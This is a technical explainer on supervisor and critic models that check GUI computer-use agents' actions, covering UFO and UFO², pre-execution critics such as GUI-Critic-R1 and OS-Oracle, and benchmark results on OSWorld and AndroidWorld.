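# Supervisor Agents in GUI Automation: Checking Each Action Against the Screen, Rolling Back and Retrying

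## The screenshot-and-action loop and the supervisor's place in it

A computer-use agent is a program that operates other software as a person would, through its windows, menus and buttons. A large model takes a screenshot and an instruction in ordinary language as input and returns one action, such as a click at certain coordinates or some text to type. Conventional code carries out the action and takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. Older automation of graphical user interfaces (GUIs) replays fixed scripts, which fail when a button moves. An agent can look for the moved button, but it can also click the wrong one.

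A supervisor is a second model, or ordinary code, that checks the actions of the first model, the actor, for errors. When it finds one, it can have the action undone and ask for a new attempt. Researchers also call it a verifier, critic, judger, tracker or reflector. How many errors it can catch depends on what evidence it receives and at which point in the cycle.

### The loop, step by step

An actor might be given the instruction "export the sheet Q3 as a CSV file to the Reports folder". A CSV file is plain text, with one line per table row and commas between the cells. Spreadsheet programs normally save only the active sheet to CSV, so the actor must first click the tab "Q3". It then opens the File menu, chooses Save As, picks CSV as the file type, switches to the Reports folder, types a name and presses Save. The task takes seven or eight steps, which a person can complete in half a minute.

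Write $g$ for the instruction, $s_t$ for the screen at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action. The actor chooses

$$a_t = \pi(g, h_t, s_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the model and $h_t$ is its record of earlier screens and actions. The computer executes $a_t$, and the agent observes the next screen, $s_{t+1}$. Han, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, describe the same loop for their desktop agent VLAA-GUI. They fold the instruction, the history and the current screen into one summary, from which the model picks its next action. The loop ends when the actor declares the task done or when it has used up its budget of steps, often 50 or 100.

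Neither model directly observes $x_t$, the full state of the computer, which includes the contents of every file, the settings and the clipboard. The screen $s_t$ is only a partial view of it. The user cares about $x_t$, since the request is for a file with certain contents in a certain place, but the actor and most supervisors see only $s_t$. A screenshot can also be out of date. Han and colleagues note that the interface may lag behind an action, so a screenshot taken immediately leaves the outcome unclear.

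### Pixels and control metadata

The evidence in $s_t$ comes in two kinds. The first is the pixels of the screenshot, which are available for every program and show what a human user would see. But the model has to interpret them, and it can misread small type or misjudge a position by the width of a button.

Control metadata is the information the operating system reports about interface elements. It exists mainly for screen readers, which speak the contents of a window to blind users. The system arranges the elements in an accessibility tree, where a window contains a toolbar and the toolbar contains buttons. On Windows, programs read this tree through UI Automation. They can read each element's name, type, bounding rectangle and whether it is enabled, and for some elements also a state, such as whether a tab is selected. In the export task, the tree can therefore show whether Q3 is the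 selected sheet, whereas a model working from pixels would have to notice a slight difference in shading. However, the tree can be incomplete, because programs that draw their own interface may expose only a single blank rectangle, and careless developers may leave many buttons unnamed.

In Set-of-Mark, software draws a numbered label on each element in the screenshot, using positions from the accessibility tree or an image detector. The model answers "click 14", and code translates the number back into coordinates. The model doesn't have to estimate a position, but a missing or misplaced label still sends the click to the wrong place. In the first experiments on OSWorld, the standard test of desktop agents, the tree and the labels helped some models and misled others.

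Microsoft's Windows agents UFO and UFO² use both screenshots and accessibility metadata, but most agents now work from screenshots alone. In Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a vendor's copy of the official results on the corrected version of OSWorld, nearly every entry has a "No" in the column for the accessibility tree. However, *StateAct* reports that a method that puts program state before pixels raised a 31-billion-parameter model from 66.9% to 81.1% on OSWorld-Verified. A supervisor can also use different evidence from its actor, such as metadata to check a click that the actor chose from the screenshot alone.

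### Four ways to get the export wrong

The export task can go wrong in many ways. Four of them, listed from most to least visible, cover most of what a supervisor must handle.

The simplest failure is a click that does nothing. The actor misses the File menu by a few pixels, or clicks while the program is still loading, and $s_{t+1}$ looks just like $s_t$. The supervisor can detect this by comparing the two images, without understanding spreadsheets. But the comparison can mislead, because a slow program may respond a second later, and some correct actions, such as saving a file under its existing name, barely change the screen.

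If the actor instead opens the menu and picks Print when it should have picked Save As, the screen changes a good deal. The supervisor can tell that something happened by comparing screenshots, but to tell that it was the wrong thing, it also needs the instruction or the actor's stated intention. With either one, the mistake is easy to detect, because the print dialog's title remains in both the pixels and the metadata until somebody closes the dialog.

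A file of the right type saved in the wrong folder is harder to catch. The save dialog opens on Documents, and the actor sets the type to CSV and presses Save without switching to Reports. The error is visible in only one line of the dialog. Once the dialog closes, the spreadsheet window looks much as it would after a correct export. A supervisor that receives the screenshot taken before the click on Save can still catch the error, but one that starts checking two steps later has to go back through the earlier screenshots or open the folder.

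The worst of the four errors is exporting the wrong sheet under the right file name. The actor never clicks the Q3 tab, so Q2 stays in front, and it writes a file called Q3.csv to the Reports folder. The name, type and folder are all correct, so a folder listing looks the same as after a successful run, except perhaps for the file size. The only sign on the screen is the highlighted tab at the bottom of the window, which nothing draws attention to, and similar errors can leave no visible sign at all. Confirming the mistake requires opening the file and comparing its numbers with the sheet.

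### Where a supervisor can step in

A check before execution uses $g$, $s_t$ and $a_t$. Because the action has not happened yet, a rejection requires one more call to the actor and leaves nothing to repair. The supervisor can stop a click if the actor has announced that it will save the file but the metadata at the chosen coordinates read "Print". It can also stop a click on Save while the dialog still shows Documents, or while the wrong tab is in front, provided that it checks the screen against the instruction. It cannot foresee that a correct click will fail because the program is busy.

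After execution, the supervisor also has $s_{t+1}$, so it can detect a click that did nothing or an unexpected print dialog. But any effects of the action have already occurred, and although a dialog is easy to close, a sent email can't be taken back.

Some faults appear only over several steps, when each action looks reasonable but the sequence makes no progress. VLAA-GUI's Loop Breaker module checks for these faults after every action. It intervenes when the last two actions were the same and neither visibly changed the screen, or when the last three screens all look alike. Simple counters are enough for both rules. For less regular patterns, such as a long detour through the wrong settings page, the module uses a model to judge from the recent trajectory whether the actor should try a different approach.

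The supervisor's remaining chance to check the work comes when the actor declares the task done. A completion check compares the final screen, and usually some of the history, with the instruction. Han and colleagues' agent lists success criteria at the start, each of which it must be able to observe in the interface. For the export, an obvious criterion would be that a file named Q3.csv appears in the Reports folder, but an export of the wrong sheet would also meet it. Where a requirement concerns hidden state, Han and colleagues use an observable stand-in if there is one, and they list the adequacy of these stand-ins among their system's limitations.

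### A separate supervisor or the actor's own review

An actor can also check itself if its prompt includes an instruction to begin each turn by checking whether the last action had the intended effect. This adds little work, since the model has to read the new screen anyway. The actor can also use its earlier reasoning, whereas an outside supervisor that receives only "click at 412, 230" has to infer what the click was for.

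The drawback is that the same assumptions produce the action and the review. An actor that has assumed it is on sheet Q3 will tend to interpret the next screen accordingly. VLAA-GUI therefore uses both arrangements at the end of a task. The actor first checks its own list of criteria. If all are satisfied, a separate model call with its own instructions returns to the user's original wording and requires visible evidence. The attempt ends only when both checks pass. Han and colleagues include the second check because a criterion missing from the initial list would otherwise stay missing.

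Separation is a matter of degree, though. In their experiments, the same underlying model fills both roles, and the judge differs from the actor only in its prompt and a lower randomness setting. The judge is therefore less biased toward the actor's plan, but it would share any weakness the actor has in reading small text. A supervisor built on a different model is more likely to make different mistakes. Ordinary code that looks for a new file in the Reports folder doesn't have to read small text on the screen, but it can check only what its programmer thought of.

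### How capable the agents are now

OSWorld consists of 369 tasks in virtual machines. A script inspects the machine's final state to decide whether the agent succeeded, so the score depends on $x_t$ and not on what the screen shows. When the benchmark came out in 2024, the best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks. XLANG Lab, the research group that maintains it, later worked through more than 300 pieces of feedback and released a revised version, OSWorld-Verified. Han and colleagues put the human reference level at 72.4%. In Yutori's copy of the results, from August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 reaches 86.0% on its own and a system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent reaches 90.2%, each in a single run. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page distinguishes models from agentic frameworks, which wrap models in further code. Intelligence-Indeed Agent is a framework, as any actor with a supervisor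 would be.

These figures depend somewhat less on clicking than they seem to. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that in another 30% scripts can replace much of the intended work in the interface. It also judged about 10% of the tasks to be invalid because of serious errors. If the corrected version has a similar error rate, the benchmark can measure little improvement beyond a score of 90%.

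XLANG Lab has since built a harder test. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. It reports the share of tasks an agent completes in full and a partial score based on an average of 27 checkpoints per task. At its release in June 2026, the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks in full and had a partial score of 54.8%. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page now has Claude Opus 5 in first place, with 44.33% of tasks completed in full and a partial score of 77.67%, which means it earned about 60% of the credit on the tasks it failed. The same model at the same effort setting also appears further down with 31.43% of tasks completed, and the page doesn't explain the difference. The two entries may come from different versions of the test, since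 Steel.dev, which tracks such results, warns that the June and August releases differ in tasks and grading.

The newest scores, on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page from November 2026, are for a further revision, OSWorld 2.1. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 89.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 87.2%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 81.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 79.5%. These are all partial scores on the tasks that run offline, and the page has no figures for full completion. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, that model is also faster than its predecessor, taking roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task in a simulation instead of 75.

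*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam as a broader test, with more than a thousand tasks from 55 professional subfields. Agents use both graphical programs and the terminal. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Snorkel AI's ranking for version 1.1 with a pass rate of 47.5%.

XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* found that agents carried out individual actions well in long tasks, but dropped constraints the user had stated, missed information that arrived midway, and skipped verification. They spent less than 7% of their budget on detecting and repairing their own errors. Newer agents have since overtaken the ones it analyzed, and the proportions may have changed. But these failures are more like using the wrong folder or sheet than like a click that does nothing, and a supervisor is least likely to catch such errors by glancing at the next screenshot.

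## What UFO and UFO² check on the Windows desktop

UFO and UFO² use control metadata mainly to check whether a button or menu item is available, and rely on the model that selected it to determine whether it is the right one.

### One agent picks the application and another works in it

*UFO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4V. HostAgent receives a screenshot of the whole desktop and a list of the open applications, then picks the application to use and writes a rough plan for the request. AppAgent operates that application step by step. If the request needs another program, AppAgent returns the request to HostAgent, which picks again. In one demonstration, UFO took the action items from a Word document, described a diagram it had opened in Photos, and put both into an email in Outlook.

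AppAgent chooses from a list of controls, the Windows term for elements such as buttons, text boxes and tabs. UFO gets them from UI Automation through the Python library pywinauto. It keeps only enabled controls of ten types and draws a Set-of-Mark number on each. A window can have hundreds of controls, and that many labels would hide the interface, so AppAgent can request a new screenshot with fewer labels.

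The list omits any control that UI Automation doesn't report. UFO did worst in Adobe Acrobat, completing three of five requests. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the many Acrobat controls that UI Automation doesn't support.

### The actor reviews its own last step

Before each decision, AppAgent receives three screenshots. One is from the previous step, with a red outline around the control that AppAgent used. The other two show the current window, one clean and one with the numbered labels. AppAgent also receives the names and types of the controls, the user's request, its own earlier plan, and a record of past thoughts, actions and results.

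In UFO, the model must include an observation in its answer, describing the current window and analyzing whether the last action took effect. Other fields give the next control, the operation to perform on it, the task's status and an updated plan. UFO therefore checks the last action and chooses the next one in the same model call.

Suppose AppAgent is exporting sheet Q3 to a CSV file and clicks File while the program is busy. The current window looks just like the previous screenshot, and the red outline marks where a menu should have opened, so the model can detect that the click failed. The outline doesn't help much if AppAgent never selected the Q3 tab. After AppAgent clicks Save, the outline marks that button, the dialog has closed as expected, and the action appears to have taken effect.

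The prompt also includes an instruction to revise the plan at every step. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the plan is to click New Email, but Outlook is showing a page without that button, so the revised plan starts by returning to the main page. In the same way, AppAgent could close a print dialog that it opened by mistake. This would be an ordinary action, which AppAgent would take only if the screen looked wrong to it, and no other component could order it to do so.

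The detailed results contain some evidence that UFO recovers from mistakes. It took five steps to copy a file to the Documents folder, three of them correct, and ten steps to save an email attachment, seven of them correct. Both attempts still counted as successes. It's unclear how much the review of the last action contributed. In *UFO*, the conference version of the paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) removed parts of the system one at a time. The success rate fell from 86% to 72% without screenshots, to 76% without written reasoning and to 80% without the numbered labels. They did not test removing only the previous screenshot or only the question about the last action.

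### Confirmation before sensitive actions

UFO asks the user for approval before taking an action that could do lasting harm. The 2024 paper lists sending a message, deleting or modifying files, closing a window, using the webcam or microphone, installing or removing software, and retrieving browser history or passwords. The list is deliberately incomplete because AppAgent decides whether each action is sensitive. If it is, AppAgent sets the status to PENDING, and UFO holds the action until the user approves it. In the conference version, users can add to the list of sensitive actions.

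This check looks for dangerous actions, not incorrect ones, although a user who reads the confirmation request carefully may notice a mistake. Sending an email with the wrong attachment should trigger a request because sending any email should. Exporting the wrong sheet probably would not, because it only creates a new file.

Zhang and colleagues report that UFO asked for confirmation in 85.7% of the cases that called for it, a rate based on very few cases. Their appendix marks 13 requests as sensitive, and UFO failed to ask about two of them, which gives 84.6%. The published rate matches 12 out of 14. The extra case may be the email from the demonstration, where UFO did ask, but which the appendix lists as not sensitive. The two misses were clearing a recording from a PowerPoint slide and sending a smiley on WeChat, even though sending a message is the first entry on its developers' list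 of sensitive actions.

### A success rate of 86%, from the best of three runs

The UFO team tested UFO on WindowsBench, a set of 50 requests that the team wrote, with five for each of nine applications and five that involve several applications. UFO completed 86% of them, in 5.48 steps on average. GPT-4 completed 42% and GPT-3.5 24%, but neither model saw the screen or operated the computer. They wrote instructions that a person carried out. The comparison therefore reflects the value of seeing the screen more than the value of UFO's checks.

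The team also ran each request three times and kept the run with the highest share of correct steps, for UFO and the baselines alike. If a single run succeeds with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^3$$

This equals 86% when $p$ is about 48%. Because requests differ in difficulty, the average single-run rate is above 48% and could be as high as 86%.

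The conference version adds two agents that do operate the computer and use the same model. OS-Copilot completed 58% of the requests and Cradle 70%. Neither has a confirmation feature, so both have a safeguard rate of 0%. People scored all of these results by hand.

UFO did much worse on tests written by other groups and scored by scripts. In *UFO²*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran it with the newer model GPT-4o. It completed 19.5% of the 154 tasks in Windows Agent Arena and 12.2% of those in OSWorld-W, the 49 OSWorld tasks adapted to Windows. These tasks are harder, but the gap is too large to treat the 86% as an estimate of UFO's general reliability.

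### How UFO² finds the controls

In UFO², HostAgent divides a request into subtasks, opens the necessary applications and creates an AppAgent for each. Both agents run as finite-state machines, so each is always in one of a few defined states. AppAgent works in CONTINUE, waits for the user's approval in PENDING, and ends a completed subtask in FINISH. It stops in FAIL after a problem it cannot recover from, such as a crash or a missing permission. HostAgent has states with the same names and a fifth, ASSIGN, in which it gives a subtask to an AppAgent. Neither agent has a state for an action that was carried out but was wrong.

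UFO² reports a manual review of every failure of a base version that used only UI Automation and GPT-4o, and sorts the failures into three groups. In plan errors, the agent misunderstood the task or its plan was incomplete. In execution errors, the plan was reasonable but the agent picked the wrong control or did something unintended with it. In control detection failures, the agent never found a control it needed.

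On Windows Agent Arena, the base version completed 23.4% of the tasks. Undetected controls accounted for over 62% of its failures, or more than 70 of about 118. Zhang and colleagues point to programs such as LibreOffice that don't follow the accessibility standards closely. OSWorld-W mostly uses Microsoft's own Office programs, which expose their controls better, and plan errors were more common there. A supervisor that checked AppAgent's choices would have come too late to prevent most of the failures on Windows Agent Arena, because the right control was not among the options.

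The full version of UFO² therefore adds a vision model, OmniParser-v2, which finds controls in the screenshot. UI Automation first supplies all the controls that are visible and enabled, with their names, types and rectangles. OmniParser-v2 supplies its own rectangles, and UFO² compares the two lists by how much the rectangles overlap. For rectangles $A$ and $B$, the measure is

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

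or the area they share divided by the area they cover together. If a visual detection has an overlap above 10% with any control from UI Automation, UFO² treats it as a duplicate and drops it. The remaining detections go into the same list as the other controls, in a software wrapper that makes them look like controls from UI Automation. However, a visual detection comes only with a type, a position and a confidence score. Windows has not reported that the control is enabled.

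Adding the vision model raised success on Windows Agent Arena from 23.4% to 26.6% with GPT-4o and from 25.3% to 27.9% with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On OSWorld-W, success rose from 24.5% to 28.6% with o1 but stayed at 22.4% with GPT-4o. The combined list turned 12.5% of GPT-4o's earlier failures on OSWorld-W into successes, so the agent must also have failed tasks that it had completed with UI Automation alone.

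UFO² can also bypass the interface by calling a program's own functions. In the paper's example, exporting an Excel sheet to CSV takes five steps through the menus but only one call to a function named save_as. With the call, the agent can't click Print by mistake or get lost in the dialog. But the function saves the current sheet, so if the wrong sheet is in front, it exports that one.

### Several actions from one model call

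In the UFO² team's measurements, a model call took about ten seconds and accounted for most of the time in each step. To save calls, UFO² can have the model predict several actions at once, a method that Zhang and colleagues call speculative multi-action execution. The name refers to processors that start on later instructions before they know whether they will need them. It works as follows:

1. From the current state of the interface, $C_0$, the model predicts $k$ actions. Each consists of a control $c_i$ and an operation $o_i$, such as a click.
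2. Before action $i$, ordinary code asks UI Automation whether the control is still usable in the latest state, $C_{i-1}$:

$$\text{enabled}(c_i, C_{i-1}) \;\wedge\; \text{visible}(c_i, C_{i-1})$$

3. If both conditions hold, the code executes the action and reads the new state, $C_i$. It then moves on to the next action.
4. If either condition fails, the code stops, reports which actions it has completed, and has the model make a new plan from the current state.

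In the paper's example, AppAgent plans to click Paste, then Quick Style, then Grid Filled. Paste and Quick Style pass the test, and the code clicks them. It then finds that the Grid Filled control is gone, probably because clicking Quick Style changed the layout. The code stops and returns the partial result, and AppAgent plans again with the first two clicks still in effect. The test prevents a click on a missing control, but it does not establish whether Paste inserted the right content in the right place.

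The savings depend heavily on the tasks:

| Tasks | Model | Steps, one action per call | Steps, several actions per call | Saving | Success rate, one action → several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Agent Arena | GPT-4o | 10.00 | 8.78 | 12% | 23.4% → 23.4% |
| Windows Agent Arena | o1 | 9.95 | 8.85 | 11% | 25.3% → 24.7% |
| OSWorld-W | GPT-4o | 13.30 | 7.40 | 44% | 22.4% → 24.5% |
| OSWorld-W | o1 | 6.80 | 3.30 | 51.5% | 24.5% → 26.5% |

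The team describes the result as a reduction in inference cost of up to 51.5%. That figure comes from the bottom row of the table, which averages the ten tasks that o1 completed in both modes. It measures model calls, and the saving in money may be smaller because a call that predicts several actions has to produce more text. The table leaves out the calls made in failed attempts. Each change in the success rate amounts to a single task, so the experiment shows no clear effect on reliability.

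### Whether an action is possible and whether it is right

All four export errors described earlier would pass the check that a control is visible and enabled. The File menu is visible and enabled even when a busy program ignores the click. Print and Save As are both available. The Save button is enabled even if the dialog shows the wrong folder or the wrong sheet is in front. Most of the execution errors in the team's own analysis would also pass, because AppAgent chose the wrong control from those available. To catch these errors, a supervisor has to compare the action with the instruction, as the critics in some other systems do.

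Predicting several actions at once also means that AppAgent reviews its work less often. With one action per call, it sees the new screen after every click and has to consider whether the click worked. With five, it sees the result only at the end, when four more actions may have followed a mistake. The UFO² paper says the method keeps the correctness guarantees of validation at each step, but *Speculative Multi-Action Execution*, part of Microsoft's current documentation, lists the loss of per-step validation as a drawback. The two accounts differ in what they count as validation, since the code still tests every control even though the model no longer looks at every result.

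Microsoft advises against the method for error-prone applications where every step needs validation, and for tasks that need the user's confirmation between actions. Yet in one of Microsoft's own examples, a single model call covers every step of sending an email, from opening Outlook to clicking Send. Checking that the Send button is visible and enabled would not catch a wrong address.

The current software has no separate check of an action's effect in the normal one-action mode either. Microsoft's *AppAgent Processing Strategy* divides each step into four phases: collecting screenshots and controls, calling the model, executing the action, and recording what happened. The execution phase returns a status, such as SUCCESS with the message that the control was clicked. This status shows only that the click went through, not whether it had the intended result. The next prompt lists the last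 successful actions, so if AppAgent clicked Print by mistake, that click is on the list. AppAgent also receives the screenshot from the previous step and can notice the error there, but the list suggests that the action went well.

If an action fails outright, the software logs the failure and continues with the next step. It automatically repeats model calls, three times by default, but only when the call fails or the answer isn't in a readable format. A well-formed answer that names the wrong button therefore goes straight to execution.

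A counter also tracks repeated actions, and Microsoft describes it as a way to detect loops. It treats two actions as the same if the function and its arguments match. The arguments can include the control's number, and UFO² renumbers the controls when the screen changes, so clicks on control 1 in two successive dialogs may count as a repetition even though they press different buttons.

### Judgments of finished work

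When an AppAgent reports that it has finished, HostAgent looks at the task again. Microsoft's *HostAgent State Machine* lists completion verification among HostAgent's duties, and in the walkthrough in Microsoft's system overview, *UFO²*, HostAgent verifies the task before returning success. This is the closest UFO² comes to a separate supervisor during a task, but the check happens between subtasks, too late to stop a wrong click within one.

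Another component, EvaluationAgent, judges completed work from the log and the screenshots. According to Microsoft's *EvaluationAgent*, the agent breaks the request into smaller goals, judges each one separately, and combines the results into a yes, a no or an unsure. By default it evaluates a whole session, from the user's first request to the end of the work, including any follow-up requests. Users can also have it evaluate each round, which covers a single request. Microsoft warns that its judgments may be wrong and recommends using them as guidance.

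EvaluationAgent is only partly independent of AppAgent, because it receives AppAgent's observations, thoughts and comments for each step along with the screenshots. If AppAgent wrongly wrote that it was exporting Q3, EvaluationAgent would receive that claim alongside a screenshot in which only the shading of a tab showed the mistake.

The evaluator's mistakes can also affect later tasks. UFO² used the evaluator to pick out successful runs, summarized them, and gave AppAgent up to three summaries as examples for similar tasks. A failed task that the evaluator accepts could therefore become an example to follow. On Windows Agent Arena, adding such examples raised GPT-4o's success rate from 23.4% to 26.6% but lowered o1's from 25.3% to 20.8%. The UFO² paper doesn't explain the drop, which may be unrelated to the evaluator's mistakes.

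### No function for undoing an action

Neither the UFO and UFO² papers nor Microsoft's current documentation of how AppAgent acts and changes state describes a function that returns an application to an earlier state. After an invalid prediction in a batch, the published algorithm keeps the actions it has completed and plans onward from there, as it does after Paste and Quick Style, although Microsoft writes that such a prediction requires "full sequence rollback and retry". The UFO² paper mentions workflows that resume from intermediate checkpoints when it describes how AppAgent can pause and continue, but it doesn't mention saving a copy of the application or its files.

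UFO² can work in a separate desktop session, which the user sees as a window on the normal desktop. This keeps the agent and the user from competing for the mouse, and keeps stray windows off the user's desktop. However, the session runs on the same machine with the user's identity and credentials, so a file the agent deletes there is gone for the user too.

Microsoft's *AppAgent State Machine* describes seven states in the current version of AppAgent, and none of them is for undoing an action. SCREENSHOT has the agent label the controls again after the interface has changed, and ERROR ends the work after an unhandled fault. CONFIRM has taken over the approval of sensitive actions, while PENDING is now for questions such as which file name to use. If the user has switched off the safeguard setting, CONFIRM lets the action proceed without asking. If the user rejects the action, the software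 ends the subtask without asking the model for a better one and records it as FINISH, which is also the status for success.

Microsoft describes FAIL as recoverable and says that HostAgent can retry the failed subtask or take a different approach. However, the accompanying code puts HostAgent into its own FINISH state, so it's not clear that a retry follows. Any retry would start from whatever the failed attempt left on the screen and in the files.

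*UFO³* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the system to several devices at once, such as a Windows desktop and a group of Linux servers. It breaks a request into a graph of subtasks, whose connections show which subtasks must wait for others. When a subtask fails, UFO³ can retry it, move it to another device or rewrite the rest of the graph. The "easy rollback" mentioned in the paper refers to the tools that edit the graph. The team tested recovery by making device agents fail, which is a different problem from a working agent clicking the wrong button.

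The device agents have become simpler. According to Microsoft's *MobileAgent State Machine* and *LinuxAgent State Machine*, the agents for Android and Linux have only the states CONTINUE, FINISH and FAIL, with none for confirmation. UFO³ can edit only subtasks that have not started yet. If a completed subtask exported the wrong sheet, the coordinating agent could add another subtask to fix it, but it would first have to detect the error even though the device agent had reported success.

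## Checking an action before it is executed

UFO²'s precondition test establishes only that a control is visible and enabled. A pre-execution critic also judges whether using that control would help with the task. It works as follows:

1. The actor proposes an action $a_t$, and the software holds it back.
2. The critic receives the instruction $g$, the history $h_t$, the current screen $s_t$ and the proposed action. It returns a reason $r_t$ and a verdict $j_t$:

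$$(r_t, j_t) = C(g, h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

3. If the verdict is positive, the software executes the action.
4. If it is negative, the actor receives the reason, in some systems along with a suggestion, and proposes again, up to a fixed number of times.

Checking an action before it is executed matters most when the action is hard or impossible to undo, such as a deletion or a payment. *Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to rename an audio recording but is about to press Delete. The paper's critic model, GUI-Critic-R1, rejects the click and directs the agent to the Rename button.

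A critic that checks an action before it is executed has to predict what the action will do. GUI-Critic-R1 describes the screenshot, writes out the most likely result of the action, and then gives its criticism, a verdict and a suggestion. For a click on an unlabeled icon, the prediction depends on the model's knowledge of the program. The screen may also change between the check and the click.

Wanyan and colleagues think that a lack of such knowledge explains their results with GPT-4o on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on an emulated phone. The agent completed 22.4% of the tasks without a critic and the same share when GPT-4o judged its actions in advance. When GPT-4o judged them afterwards, the agent completed 25.0%, which is only three more tasks.

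### How OS-Oracle learned to recognize wrong actions

A critic needs examples of wrong actions to learn from, and these are scarce. Recorded demonstrations consist almost entirely of correct steps, while a failed attempt doesn't show which step caused the failure. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, therefore took correct steps from seven public datasets and turned them into mistakes by rule. They made four kinds:

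- **Failed operations.** The agent types before it has clicked on the text field, repeats a click that already worked, or keeps scrolling at the end of a page.
- **Missed recoveries.** The software swaps in a screen from another recording, as if the agent had ended up somewhere unexpected. Every action except going back then counts as wrong.
- **Mistimed endings.** The agent declares an unfinished task done, or carries on after finishing.
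- **Wrong elements.** The action stays the same, but it lands on a different button or field that a detector found on the screen.

The last kind resembles picking Print instead of Save As. None of the four rules targets a click on Save while the wrong sheet is active. In that case the click is normal, and the mistake is a missed step.

GPT-4o then wrote a short explanation for each example. For the wrong actions, its prompt included the type and cause of the error. Wu and colleagues dropped the examples on which GPT-4o disagreed with the label. That left 162,760 correct and 150,667 wrong actions, of which 58% came from phones, 23% from desktops and 19% from the web.

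The critic, OS-Oracle-7B, is a version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the first stage of training, it learned to reproduce the explanations and verdicts. The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote a group of answers, and training favored those that scored above the group's average. The score was

$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{consistency}}$$

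The consistency term is there because the model's explanation sometimes supported an action that its verdict rejected. To detect this, code counts approving and disapproving words in the explanation, and a small language model breaks ties. Adding the term raised the share of explanations that matched their verdicts from 90.5% to 99.6%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 66.1% to 65.3%. A coherent explanation still helps an actor that has to revise its action.

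### Results on the benchmark and in live tasks

Wu and colleagues also built a test, OS-Critic Bench, with 738 proposed actions: 438 on phones, 152 on desktops and 148 on the web. Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed the actions, and human experts labeled each as right or wrong. The experts accepted an action that differed from the recorded demonstration if it still served the task.

OS-Oracle-7B judged 68.0% of the actions correctly, close to GPT-5 (68.2%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (67.6%) and well above its base model (58.3%) and GUI-Critic-R1 (59.5%). But on the desktop cases it scored 65.8%, compared with 74.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 73.7% for GPT-5.

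Half of the actions in the test are wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. In use, an actor is usually right far more than half the time, so a critic with the same accuracy raises a larger share of false alarms. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposed actions are right, and a critic judges 68% of both right and wrong ones correctly. It rejects 68 of the 100 wrong actions but also 288 of the 900 right ones, so about four in five of its rejections are false alarms.

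The live test shows whether such a critic still helps. After a rejection, the actor had up to three attempts to find a better action before execution went ahead. The supplement to *OS-Oracle* has the full results, as the percentage of tasks completed:

| Benchmark | Actor | No critic | OS-Oracle-7B | GUI-Critic-R1 | GPT-4o as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 29.2 | 31.0 | 24.2 | 28.5 |
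| OSWorld | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.0 | 11.6 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| AndroidWorld | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 31.6 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 30.2 |
| AndroidWorld | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.4 | 31.9 | 29.4 | 24.0 |

With OS-Oracle-7B as its critic, UI-TARS, a model built for operating interfaces, completed about seven more tasks on OSWorld and two more on AndroidWorld. Both alternatives made UI-TARS perform worse. The general-purpose Qwen model gained much more from OS-Oracle-7B, which Wu and colleagues attribute to Qwen following instructions better and so making better use of the critic's feedback. But Qwen also started from 5.0% on OSWorld, which left far more mistakes to correct. Both actors perform far below current agents, which complete over 80% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, so the results are weak evidence of whether OS-Oracle-7B would help those agents.

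### Invented mistakes, real mistakes and long reasoning

GUI-Critic-R1 came out half a year before OS-Oracle and was trained on far less data, about 11,000 examples, all from phones. To collect wrong actions, Wanyan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B attempt steps with a known answer and kept its errors. They used GPT-4o to check the labels. During reinforcement learning, the critic was also rewarded if its suggested alternative matched the known answer.

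When Wanyan and colleagues trained the critic on randomly chosen actions instead of real mistakes, its accuracy on their phone test fell from 69.2% to 50.5%, no better than guessing. Random errors are too easy to spot, so the critic learns little from them. Trained on real mistakes, GUI-Critic-R1 raised success on AndroidWorld from 22.4% to 27.6%, or six more tasks. It transferred poorly to the desktop, where UI-TARS lost five points on OSWorld when using it.

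In *GAIA*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue against training a critic on invented mistakes and against having it reason at length. They ran two versions of UI-TARS on recorded phone tasks and compared each action with the recorded one, which produced about 270,000 examples, half of them wrong actions. Their critic answers only "correct" or "wrong", and the probability of that word serves as its confidence. They then used the critic to guide the agents, collected another 81,500 examples from those runs, and trained a second version of the critic on all the examples.

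On test actions gathered in the same way, the one-word critic was right 83.2% of the time, its second version 83.6%, and a critic that reasoned first 70.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that intuitive judgment works better, but the reasoning critic was trained on only 30,000 examples, a fraction of what the others had, so its lower accuracy could be due to the reasoning, the smaller dataset, or both. The one-word critic's speed advantage is clearer, since one word takes less time to generate than a paragraph.

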